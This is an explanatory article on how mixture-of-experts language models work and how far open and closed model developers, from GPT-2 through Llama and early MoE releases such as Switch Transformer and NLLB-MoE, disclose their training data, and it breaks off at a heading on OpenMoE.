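# Which open mixture-of-experts language models disclose their training data

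## Mixture-of-experts models and what a release can contain

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any one piece of text. A very large model can therefore run with roughly as much computation as a much smaller one. Since 2021, companies and research groups have released many MoE models for download, but only a few releases included the training text. Anyone can run and modify the other models, but only their developers know what text they were trained on.

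A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are stored numbers that start out random. In pretraining, the developer feeds a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, through the model in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that actually came next get a slightly higher probability. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) pretrained the model in *OLMoE* on about 5.1 trillion tokens. Further training on much smaller sets of instructions and rated answers then turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

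### How an MoE layer works

Nearly all current language models are stacks of similar blocks. A typical block has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) puts their share at about 90% in Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM. In a dense model, every token uses every parameter. An MoE model has several feed-forward networks, called experts, side by side in some or all of its blocks. A small learned layer, the router, chooses among the experts for each token.

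A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, x. Four steps follow.

1. The router computes one score per expert from x. Together these scores are r(x).
2. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest weights and skips the others.
4. Each remaining expert i computes its output E_i(x). The layer multiplies that output by the expert's weight and adds up the results.

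As a formula:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}k(r(x))} \text{softmax}(r(x))_i \, E_i(x)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two of them for each token, and the router gives one token the scores 1, 2, −1 and 0. Softmax turns these into the weights 0.237, 0.644, 0.032 and 0.087. The layer runs experts 1 and 2, which have the highest weights, and skips experts 3 and 4 for this token. Real experts return lists of thousands of numbers, but suppose expert 1 returns only 4 and expert 2 only 10. The layer's output is then 0.237 × 4 + 0.644 × 10, or about 7.39.

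The two weights in that sum add up to only 0.881 because softmax ran over all four experts before the selection. *OLMoE* and the earlier *OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) both use this order. Cai and colleagues describe another version, in which the layer selects experts first and applies softmax only to those selected. The weights would then be 0.269 and 0.731, and the output would be 8.39. Because the order of these two operations changes the result even when the parameters are identical, people who download the weights also need an exact description of the architecture.

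During training, a router can settle on a few experts and leave the rest idle, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use. They also have to decide how many experts to have, how large to make them, and whether one should run for every token. Muennighoff and colleagues argue that these choices make openness more important for MoE models than for dense ones. The choices are a reason to publish code and settings more than text, but the training text also affects routing. Each expert in OpenMoE could take only a limited number of tokens, and the model dropped the excess. Xue and colleagues found that it dropped more tokens on instruction data, and suggest that the router had learned to balance its load on a different kind of text.

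### Total and active parameters

An expert that a token skips costs no computation for that token. It still has to sit in memory, because the next token may need it. So the total parameters, all the numbers the model stores, set the memory needed, while the active parameters, those in use for any one token, largely set the computation. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, needs memory for all 47 billion of its parameters but computes like a dense model of 13 billion, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. (The name suggests eight complete models of 7 billion, or 56 billion in all. An expert is only a feed-forward network, however, and the experts share everything else.)

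*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives a parameter count detailed enough to follow by hand. The model has 23 MoE layers, each with 128 experts of 9,977,856 parameters and one shared expert twice that size. For each token, six of the 128 experts run, along with the shared expert.

- All experts: 23 × (128 × 9,977,856 + 19,955,712) ≈ 29.83 billion parameters.
- Experts in use for one token: 23 × (6 × 9,977,856 + 19,955,712) ≈ 1.84 billion.
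- Everything else, such as attention and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back: about 1.92 billion.

The model has 31.75 billion parameters in total, of which 3.75 billion are active for each token. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights fill about 64 gigabytes, the same as in a dense model with that total. Processing each token takes about as much arithmetic as in a dense model less than an eighth the size.

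Even so, the paper's main figure for active parameters is 3.31 billion, because it follows the chip maker Nvidia's convention of leaving out the input table. Such differences are common. Mistral AI's documentation page *Mistral Large 4* lists 1.05 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters for the company's current flagship, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, gives 52 billion active. Both are right, because the larger number includes the input table and the output layer, as KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) explains. The total matters more to anyone who wants to run the model. Even a compressed version needs four of Nvidia's data-centre processors, Stanciuc reports, although a dense 49-billion-parameter model with the same compression would fit easily on one.

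### The parts of a release

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access through a product or interface. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and documentation of the training run, as OLMoE did in September 2024. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides a release into 17 components. Seven parts of a release matter most for training data.

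| Part | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The final values of all parameters | Run, test and modify the model, and study its inner workings |
| Licence | The legal terms for one or more parts | Find out which uses, changes and copies are lawful |
| Training code | The programs and settings behind the training run | Check the method, or apply it to other text |
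| Corpus | The text itself | Search it for a document or a test question, or train on it again |
| Data mixture | The sources, with the share of training drawn from each | Judge what kinds of text shaped the model, and assemble something similar |
| Logs | Measurements from the training run, such as the error at each step | Find where training went wrong, and compare a second run with the first |
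| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies of the model from part-way through training | Study when an ability or a habit appears |

The corpus is distinct from the data mixture, which is the share of training text drawn from each source. For the first 780 billion tokens of training, the 8-billion-parameter OpenMoE model drew half its text from The Stack, a collection of program code, and half from RedPajama, a general collection that also contains some code. Xue and colleagues came to think this was too much code and cut its share from about 52% to 15% for the rest of training. Someone who had both collections but didn't know the proportions, or when they changed, would train a different model. The number of training tokens can also differ from the size of the corpus. OLMoE trained on 5.1 trillion tokens by going through a corpus of about 4.1 trillion roughly 1.3 times.

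White and colleagues write that data is the part developers most often withhold. They ask for the processing code as well, since filtering can change a raw collection a great deal. They also separate two things that "open" can mean: which parts a release includes (its completeness) and on what terms (its openness). By one count they cite, about 65% of the models and 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing both, had no licence.

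### Four grades of data disclosure

A developer might train an MoE model on two trillion tokens of web pages, code and books, then put the weights online. It could treat the corpus in any of four ways.

- *Released*: the developer uploads the text as it stood when training began, and anyone can download it.
- *Rebuildable*: the developer uploads no text, but names the exact versions of three public collections and publishes the scripts that filter and combine them.
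- *Described*: a technical report gives the composition as 70% web pages, 20% code and 10% books. Nobody outside can tell which pages or which books.
- *Undisclosed*: the announcement mentions "a diverse, high-quality corpus" and leaves it there.

The first two grades differ less than the others do, and some assessments treat them as one. White and colleagues accept links to curated public datasets in place of the data, provided that the processing code is included. But third parties may withdraw or change those datasets, and a rebuilt corpus would then no longer match what the model was trained on. The difference between rebuildable and described data is much larger, because an outsider who has only a description can't search the text or check that the description is accurate.

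A permissive licence on the weights doesn't show whether the developer has disclosed the training data. Apache 2.0, for example, lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed material, but a developer can apply it to weights without releasing any of the training text. In an appendix to *OLMoE*, Muennighoff and colleagues list eight entries with Apache 2.0 weights among the MoE models available in 2024. For four of the eight the data was unavailable, for two the developer had described the mixture, one came with scripts for recreating the data, and one, their own, came with the corpus.

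Licences with more conditions are no better a guide to what a release discloses. Mistral Large 4 has a modified version of the permissive MIT licence that restricts selling hosted access to the model. When its weights were released on 29 October 2026, a detailed technical report was still to come, according to KIberblick. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that a formal definition of open source AI requires.

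### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Xue and colleagues call their models "fully open-sourced and reproducible". Readers may interpret this claim differently because machine-learning researchers use "reproducible" in confused and incompatible ways, as *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) argues. The word has at least three meanings, each with very different requirements for the data.

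The strictest form of reproduction is obtaining the same numbers. This can be easy for a test score, because an outsider with the weights, the test questions and the evaluation code can rerun the test without the training corpus. Reproducing a training run is very hard. It requires the same text in the same order, the same code and the same random seeds, and even that may not be enough. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, points out that a different processor, operating system or compiler setting can change the outcome of the same program. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a conference's reproducibility programme, treats a change of computer as negligible. That seems optimistic for MoE training, where a rounding difference could swap the second- and third-ranked experts when their scores are nearly equal, sending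 a token through a different sub-network.

In a looser sense, reproducing a model means retraining it by the same recipe and getting similar results. The new model's parameters will differ from the original's, but its scores should be close and support the same comparisons. McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, call this statistical replicability, as distinct from the technical replicability of exact numbers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), a replication study, similarly sorts its reruns into identical, consistent and failed. Retraining in this sense needs a corpus that is released or can at least be rebuilt. A written description is rarely enough, even for methods that need no corpus. Gundersen mentions a team that had trouble repeating the results of the Go-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero because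 the first paper left out several details.

The third meaning is confirming the same conclusion on a new model, with different text and perhaps different code. McDermott and colleagues call this conceptual replicability. Gundersen would class some of it separately, as corroboration, because a new experiment adds evidence for a hypothesis while a repeat only adds confidence in the first result. This kind of confirmation does not strictly require the original corpus. A conclusion that holds on different data is more general than one that has only been rerun, so a developer who withholds the corpus can fairly reply that others can still test its scientific claims. But if such a test fails, nobody outside the developer can tell without the original text whether the claim was wrong or the change of data caused the failure.

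Research on routing already includes a success of this third kind. Xue and colleagues found that the assignment of tokens to experts in OpenMoE settled early in pretraining and changed little afterwards. Muennighoff and colleagues then found that routing also settles early in OLMoE, which has twice as many experts per MoE layer, uses eight experts per token instead of two, and was trained on a largely different corpus.

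## 2019 to 2023: how language model developers stopped disclosing training data

In 2020 OpenAI published a table of GPT-3's training sources and the share of training drawn from each. It published no such table for GPT-4 in March 2023, and explained why. Meta named the sources of its first LLaMA model in February 2023 but had stopped doing so by July. Nearly all the models in this history are dense, but most companies that later released MoE models also did not name their training sources.

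### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It was trained on WebText, a collection of 8 million web pages linked from well-rated Reddit posts. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights because it feared that people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It released a much smaller version instead. OpenAI called this an experiment and accepted that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway. It hoped to limit who could do so at first and to give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

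OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages during 2019, with 345 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the process, reported minimal evidence of misuse. OpenAI announced the final stage as a release of code and weights, which people could misuse directly. It had published a subset of the training text, WebText, in May, but it never released the full dataset. Outsiders could still imitate the collection method, and *The Pile* (2021), an 800-gigabyte public corpus, includes a remake called OpenWebText2.

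OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-3. It never released the weights, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the size of each source, its share of training, and how many times the model went through it. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of training. An enlarged WebText made up 22%, two book collections 8% each and English Wikipedia 3%. (Rounding takes the total to 101%.) The enlarged WebText held 19 billion of the roughly 499 billion tokens available, less than 4%, but supplied 22% of the training text because OpenAI rated its quality higher and sampled it more often. Brown and colleagues also reported that a bug had left some test questions in the training data and that retraining the model would have cost too much.

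This table does not give enough detail to rebuild the corpus. Brown and colleagues called the two book collections Books1 and Books2 but did not say what was in them. OpenAI had still not released either collection when *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reviewed the common corpora. GPT-3's data is graded "described" on the four-grade scale.

Other companies published similar tables. DeepMind, in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), also showed how it chose the shares for its model Gopher. It fixed Wikipedia at 2% and code at 3%, then tried seven mixtures of the remaining four sources. The mixture it chose, which did well on all four of its tests, was half web pages, 30% books, 10% news and 10% C4, a cleaned public extract of Common Crawl. Microsoft and Nvidia, in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, at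 14.3% of training.

OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4's training data. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) mentions only "publicly available data (such as internet data)" and data licensed from other companies. The company withheld how it built the dataset, as well as the model's size, hardware and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in an interview that the secrecy was mainly about competition, and that safety would become important as models grew more capable. OpenAI did disclose a few facts about the data because readers needed them to interpret the test scores. It had deliberately included some training problems from GSM-8K, a school mathematics test, and had accidentally mixed in parts of another test, BIG-bench.

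Outsiders have since learned a little more from OpenAI's tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Developers usually build a tokenizer by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, merges the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text into one token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The order of the merges shows which pairs were most common in the sample. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) introduced a method that estimates the sample's proportions of languages, code and other text by finding the mix that best explains this order.

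- For GPT-2's tokenizer, the estimate is 99.1% English. This fits what OpenAI had disclosed, since it had filtered WebText to keep only English.
- For the tokenizer that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share, it is 62.6% code, 27.3% web pages and 6.8% books.
- For GPT-4o's, it is 39% text in languages other than English.

These estimates describe the text sample used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the pretraining corpus. They also can't show which books or web pages OpenAI used.

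### Three generations of Llama

A month before the GPT-4 report, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) at Meta published *LLaMA*, which described models deliberately trained only on public data. They criticised most existing models for relying on private or poorly documented data. They listed seven sources: Common Crawl (67%), C4 (15%), the code-hosting site GitHub, Wikipedia and books (4.5% each), scientific papers (2.5%) and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange (2%). They also named the two book collections, Project Gutenberg and Books3, and explained how they had filtered each source. From GitHub, for instance, they kept only projects under three permissive licences.

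This was enough for an independent group to attempt a copy, described in *RedPajama* (2024). The group had to write its own versions of several processing steps and choose some settings. For Common Crawl, it scored pages for quality and discarded those below 0.25, which left about as much text as Meta had used. LLaMA 1 therefore falls just short of rebuildable. Its sources are public and named, but an outsider can only approximate the text Meta made from them.

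Five months later, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described its corpus as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" and named none of them. Meta's report on Llama 3.1, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), again gave some detail, but of a different kind.

| | LLaMA 1 (February 2023) | Llama 2 (July 2023) | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
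| Sources | Seven, all named | "Publicly available sources" | Largely web pages, none named |
| Shares | For each source | None | For four broad categories |
| Filtering | Explained for each source | Almost nothing | Explained at length |
| Languages | No overall figures | Shares for 27 languages | 8% "multilingual" |
| Data from Meta's own products | Public data only | Excluded | Not mentioned |

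With Llama 2, Meta stopped disclosing the names of its data sources, their shares of the corpus and nearly all of its filtering. It instead published measurements of the finished corpus. About 90% of the documents were in English, and a classifier rated about 0.2% as probably toxic. Among documents with gendered pronouns, 51% contained a form of "he" and 28% a form of "she". A user might learn more about the model's likely biases from such figures than from a list of sources, but no outsider can check the figures.

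The Llama 3.1 report again described how Meta filtered the data, in more detail than before. Meta explained, for example, that it removed any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. The report also gave shares of the tokens again, but by subject: roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. These are harder to use than LLaMA 1's shares because a reader can't tell, for instance, whether the code came only from permissively licensed projects, as it did in LLaMA 1. The report no longer included the language figures or the assurance about Meta's own products.

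*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) traced the same changes with 24 yes-or-no criteria for pretraining disclosure. LLaMA 1 met ten, Llama 2 six and Llama 3.1 eight. LLaMA 1 and Llama 3.1 met all three criteria on data processing and Llama 2 met none, which accounts for much of the dip and recovery. Of the seven criteria about where data came from, LLaMA 1 met two, Llama 2 one and Llama 3.1 none. Islam and Zaman warn that a lost point doesn't prove that a developer deliberately withheld anything. But Meta had published a table of named sources for LLaMA 1, and it published no equivalent for either later model.

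### Dense models released with their data

Other groups released their data during the same years, so nothing technical forced the large companies to stop. BigScience, an international research collaboration, published BLOOM in July 2022. The model had 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. BigScience documented each source in its multilingual corpus and gave researchers access to a large part of it. In April 2023, weeks after the GPT-4 report, the non-profit group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters. It trained them all on its public corpus, the Pile, with the data in the same order, and published 154 checkpoints for each. In February 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released the first OLMo and its corpus of three trillion tokens. *Dolma* (2024) documents that corpus. It also summarizes other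 developers' disclosures and reports next to nothing disclosed about the data behind Anthropic's Claude.

BLOOM, Pythia and the first OLMo each met between 14 and 17 of Islam and Zaman's criteria, while none of the 27 open-weight entries in the audit met more than ten. However, none of the 14 open entries reported its mix of languages fully enough to earn a point, and only three reported their mix of subjects. Outsiders can work out the missing figures by downloading or rebuilding the text and counting.

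Meta named every source of LLaMA's training data, and the model's 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most tests. This result weakens one defense a company could have given in early 2023 for not disclosing its data, that the models with public data were weaker. Touvron and colleagues, who developed LLaMA, had themselves written that BLOOM and similar models could not compete with the best from Google and DeepMind.

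### Practice in late 2026

Closed developers still describe their training data in a few sentences. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) lists three broad kinds of source: public internet text, material from partner companies, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 (May 2025) gives a similar list but adds non-public data from third parties and text that Anthropic generated itself. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) describes a large and diverse collection of web documents, code, images, audio and video. None of the three cards names the main datasets or gives the share of each source. Little had changed by September 2026, when *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) called the training data opaque for GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark, a closed model from Meta,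 which had earlier named all of LLaMA's sources.

These companies publish far more about how their finished models behave than about the data used to train them. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers tests of how much the models help with biological weapons, how skilled they are at cyberattacks, how well they can automate AI research and how they respond to harmful requests. Such tests can show what a model does, but a reader would need the training data to find out where the behaviour came from.

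Open-weight developers tend to disclose the amount of training data and little else. Google trained the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on 8 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, but neither company published the proportions of the data mix, as *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), a study of outdated medical knowledge in language models, found no public specifics about the training data of a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI. In Islam and Zaman's audit, which covers reports up to August 2026, 23 of the 27 open-weight entries met the criterion for data size, but only five met the criterion for methods of acquiring data, two for languages, and one for the main public datasets.

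| Type of developer | Weights | Training text | What it usually discloses about the data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Withheld | Withheld | Broad kinds of source, often with a cut-off date | GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Open-weight | Released | Withheld | Number of tokens, sometimes filtering methods or broad categories | DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3, Gemma 4 |
| Fully open | Released | Released, or rebuildable from public corpora | Sources, shares and processing | OLMo 3, Instella-MoE |

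The types describe releases better than companies, since Google has models in two of the rows. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, uses the same three types and places few projects in the last.

### Reasons that developers have given

OpenAI has given two reasons in public, competition and misuse.

Developers have a fairly strong competitive reason to keep training data secret, because much of their advantage comes from it. Meta wrote in its Llama 3 report that the model's architecture hardly differed from its predecessors', and that the gains came mainly from better and more varied data and a larger training run. Meta had little to lose by publishing the architecture, since rivals already had most of it, but a full data recipe would have saved them a great deal of work. The *RedPajama* project had already shown that outsiders would quickly use such a recipe.

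But this argument justifies withholding only some of what developers keep secret. A rival could gain from knowing the exact sources, filters and proportions of the data, but would gain very little from a table of languages or from knowing whether a given test was in the corpus. OpenAI proposed a partial solution in the GPT-4 report, saying it planned to give further technical details to third parties who could weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Under a similar arrangement, an auditor could examine a corpus without any competitor seeing it.

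Fully open developers also show that a model with a published recipe can be good, at least at small sizes. The chip maker AMD trained Instella-MoE on 7.1 trillion tokens from open corpora and published the mixture. Liu and colleagues report that the base model averages 76.7 on standard tests, which makes it competitive with open-weight models that use a similar number of active parameters. However, AMD sells processors, so it loses little if others copy its model, while a company that depends on selling access to its model would lose more.

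The risk of misuse was OpenAI's reason for withholding training data in 2019 and part of its reason in 2023. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay defending the GPT-2 decision, argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that researchers had to consider the effects of what they released. This is mainly an argument for withholding weights, because someone who wants to produce spam or propaganda needs a working model, and a few terabytes of text are no use without the money and skill to train one. Disclosing the data could still help a well-funded group build a dangerous model without safeguards, and Sutskever's remark about future systems seems to refer to a risk like this. The concern has become more realistic as models have improved at biology and hacking. A closed developer can make this argument consistently, but it is much weaker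 for an open-weight developer, which has already given the finished model to anyone who wants it.

### Reasons that outsiders infer

The model reports discussed here do not give copyright, privacy or the use of a rival's outputs as a reason for withholding training data. Outsiders infer these motives from developers' incentives and timing, and the evidence is strongest for copyright.

Books3 came from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. EleutherAI included it in the Pile because long books help a model learn to handle long passages and tell coherent stories. It held around 200,000 books from pirate sources, most published in the previous 20 years and so still under copyright, according to *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023). For two years developers listed Books3 in their papers without much consequence. In July 2023, the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden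 sued Meta. Their complaint in Kadrey v. Meta quoted the LLaMA paper's statement that the corpus included Books3. Meta published Llama 2 the same month without naming its data sources.

The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Meta must have prepared at least part of the Llama 2 paper before the complaint arrived, and OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's data months before authors first sued over their books. Still, company lawyers could see from the case that a precise list of sources gives a plaintiff evidence.

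In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in Bartz v. Anthropic that training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright in American law, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) concludes that Anthropic would have had no problem if it had paid for the books. Anthropic agreed that September to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in the Kadrey case because the plaintiffs had produced too little evidence that LLaMA harmed the market for their work. He added that the ruling did not make such training lawful in general.

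These rulings give developers a strong reason to stay silent if they used pirated text, and a much weaker one if they bought or licensed it. Silence offers limited protection, because in both cases the companies had to hand over internal records showing that they had downloaded books from LibGen, a large pirate library. The public learned about the downloads only because of the lawsuits.

Developers who publish their training data also face copyright risk. EleutherAI's Pile went offline after criticism of Books3, a collection it included, and the *RedPajama* project removed Books3 from its own dataset. A newer corpus, the Common Pile, avoids the problem by including only public-domain and openly licensed text, and its makers trained two language models on it. It holds 8 terabytes of text, or some 2 trillion tokens at about four bytes per token, which is roughly an eighth of what Meta used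 for Llama 3.1. Developers who want to publish all their training data without legal risk therefore have much less text to work with.

Model reports cite privacy as a reason to remove text from training data. Meta tried to exclude sites with a lot of personal information from Llama 2's data, and filtered such sites out of Llama 3.1's data as well. Privacy is also a reasonable ground for not publishing the remaining text, because no filter catches everything and a downloadable corpus would preserve pages that people have since deleted. But withholding the text doesn't fully protect anyone, because researchers have extracted personal information from language models' outputs. It also prevents people from finding out whether a company used their data. A developer could address part of this by letting people search the corpus without downloading it. Privacy doesn't justify hiding the names and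 shares of the main sources, because they don't identify anyone.

The newest suspicion is that some developers hide their data because it includes the outputs of a rival's model. Training on a stronger model's answers, called distillation, is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all release the weights of large MoE models but not the pretraining text.

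In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as standard practice, according to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap between the two countries' models is narrowing, while two people who know the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

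Hiding a breach of a rival's terms is a plausible motive for withholding a corpus, because publishing it could expose the breach. But secrecy is poor evidence of distillation, because the American companies withhold their data too. A company that had not distilled a rival's model could support its denial by letting an independent auditor examine its training data, including the later instruction-tuning sets. Without such access, outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as the pattern of requests to the American companies' services, and those companies hold the records.

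## 2021 to August 2023: the first released mixture-of-experts models used public text

Between February 2021 and August 2023, Google, Meta and a student team in Singapore released the first large MoE models available for download. All three named their main sources of training text. Most of those sources were public, so an outsider could have rebuilt much of the text at the time. That is harder now because the hosts of several collections have withdrawn or changed them. Google also built two large MoE models but kept their weights and data private.

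| Model | Weights released | Largest version, total parameters | Training text | Data grade at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard (Google) | No | 600 billion | 25 billion translation examples, in-house | Described |
| Switch Transformer (Google) | February 2021 | 1.6 trillion | C4, 156 billion tokens | Rebuildable |
| GLaM (Google) | No | 1.2 trillion | 1.6 trillion tokens, in-house | Described |
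| Meta's MoE language models | December 2021 | 1.1 trillion | Six named corpora, 112 billion tokens | Mostly rebuildable |
| NLLB-MoE (Meta) | Mid-2022 | 54.5 billion | Sentence pairs in 202 languages | Partly rebuildable |
| OpenMoE (student team) | From August 2023 | 34 billion | RedPajama and The Stack, up to 1.1 trillion tokens | Rebuildable |

### Switch Transformer

Earlier MoE models sent each token to at least two experts, because researchers thought a router could not learn without comparing them. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) used one expert per token and found that the model was just as good and needed less computation for routing. Their largest model, Switch-C, has 2,048 experts in each MoE layer and 1.6 trillion parameters, of which each token uses about 1.5 billion. Google removed 15% of the tokens from each training passage and trained the model to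 supply them, rather than to predict the next token.

Google put the weights of nine versions online, from a small model with eight experts per MoE layer to Switch-C, according to *Models*, the download list for T5X, one of Google's training libraries. Hugging Face lists the XXL version under the Apache 2.0 licence. The XXL model on the download list has 128 experts per MoE layer, while the paper's Switch-XXL has 64, so the released model's test scores may differ from the published ones.

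All of these models trained on C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl. C4 holds 156 billion tokens, and Switch-XXL had processed 503 billion, or roughly three passes, when Fedus and colleagues tested it. At first Google distributed C4 mainly as a program that built the corpus from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Running the program took a lot of computing, but it let others rebuild the data. Ai2 later ran it and put a finished copy online, so C4 is now easier to get than when Google released the models.

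Even so, two models trained on C4 may not have trained on the same text, because C4 has more than one version. Fedus and colleagues compared their models with T5-XXL, a dense Google model trained on an earlier version of C4 that contained repeated passages. Repeated text is easier to predict, which made T5-XXL's results look better, so the researchers called their models' measured advantage a lower bound.

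### Google's unreleased models

GShard, the older of Google's two private models, is a translation system. *GShard* (2020) describes its training data as a "web-scale in-house dataset" of 25 billion examples that pair English with 100 other languages. The researchers trained on the roughly 13 billion that translate into English. They reported that the data was noisy and ranged from billions of examples for some languages to tens of thousands for others. Without the dataset, nobody outside Google could repeat the 600-billion-parameter run. The researchers also trained a trillion-parameter version, but left out its results "for the sake of reproducibility" because numerical problems made the training unstable.

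GLaM is a language model with 1.2 trillion parameters, of which 96.6 billion are active. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reported that the model beat GPT-3 on average over 29 tests and took about a third as much energy to train. The paper includes a table of the training data much like GPT-3's. News made up 650 billion of the dataset's 1.6 trillion tokens, or 40%, but only 2% of the tokens used in training, while filtered web pages made up 9% of the dataset and 42% of the tokens used in training. The rest of the training mix was 28% social media conversations, 20% books, 6% Wikipedia and 2% forums.

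Du and colleagues also explained that they chose these shares by training a small model to test how well each source performed, and that they limited small sources such as Wikipedia to avoid repeating them too often in training. They filtered the web pages with a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and a few selected sites from other pages, favouring pages with high scores but keeping some with low ones.

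Du and colleagues measured the overlap between the training data and their test questions and found about as much as in earlier work, but readers cannot verify this result.

### Meta's language and translation models

Meta released MoE language models with 15 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters in the same month that the GLaM paper appeared. The largest has about 160 times as many parameters as a dense model with 6.7 billion, but needs only 30% more computation. Meta's AI research laboratory, FAIR, published a model card and a data card with the models and restricted their intended use to research. Hugging Face's *fairseq moe 15b* is a later conversion of the original weights of the smallest MoE model, so at least that one was downloadable.

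The training data came to 453 gigabytes, from six sources:

- English web pages from Common Crawl's 2018 snapshots, filtered to resemble Wikipedia (292 GB). This is the English part of a collection called CC100.
- CC-News, 63 million English news articles from September 2016 to February 2019 (76 GB).
- OpenWebText, an open imitation of the WebText corpus behind GPT-2 (38 GB).
- CC-Stories, story-like pages from Common Crawl (31 GB).
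- English Wikipedia (12 GB).
- BookCorpus, more than 10,000 books (4 GB).

The last five had been the training data of RoBERTa, a dense model that Meta's researchers published in 2019. FAIR described all of the data as public. The text did come from public sources, but not every part was ready to download. An outsider would have had to extract the CC-News articles again from Common Crawl's news archive, and might have ended up with a slightly different set. By the time Meta released the models, the people who made BookCorpus had stopped distributing it. The data therefore rates no higher than "mostly rebuildable".

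Meta's next released MoE model, NLLB-MoE, translates between 202 languages. Its model card in *No Language Left Behind* (2022) is dated 30 June 2022 and lists a licence that forbids commercial use. The model has 12 MoE layers with 128 experts each, and two experts per layer process each token. Meta also released a 3.3-billion-parameter dense model with the same design but no experts. *Memory-efficient NLLB-200* (2022) reports that the dense model needs 6.2 gigabytes of memory, while the MoE model needs 101.5 gigabytes, or at least four large graphics processors.

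A translation model learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, so its data is usually counted in pairs instead of tokens. The NLLB corpus contains more than 18 billion pairs. Some came from existing collections, some from searching web text for sentences that matched across languages, and others from machine translation. Meta published metadata for the pairs from the web search, showing where each sentence came from, and Ai2 used it to build a copy that anyone can download. Outsiders can therefore obtain a large part of the corpus, but not all of it.

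### OpenMoE's models and data

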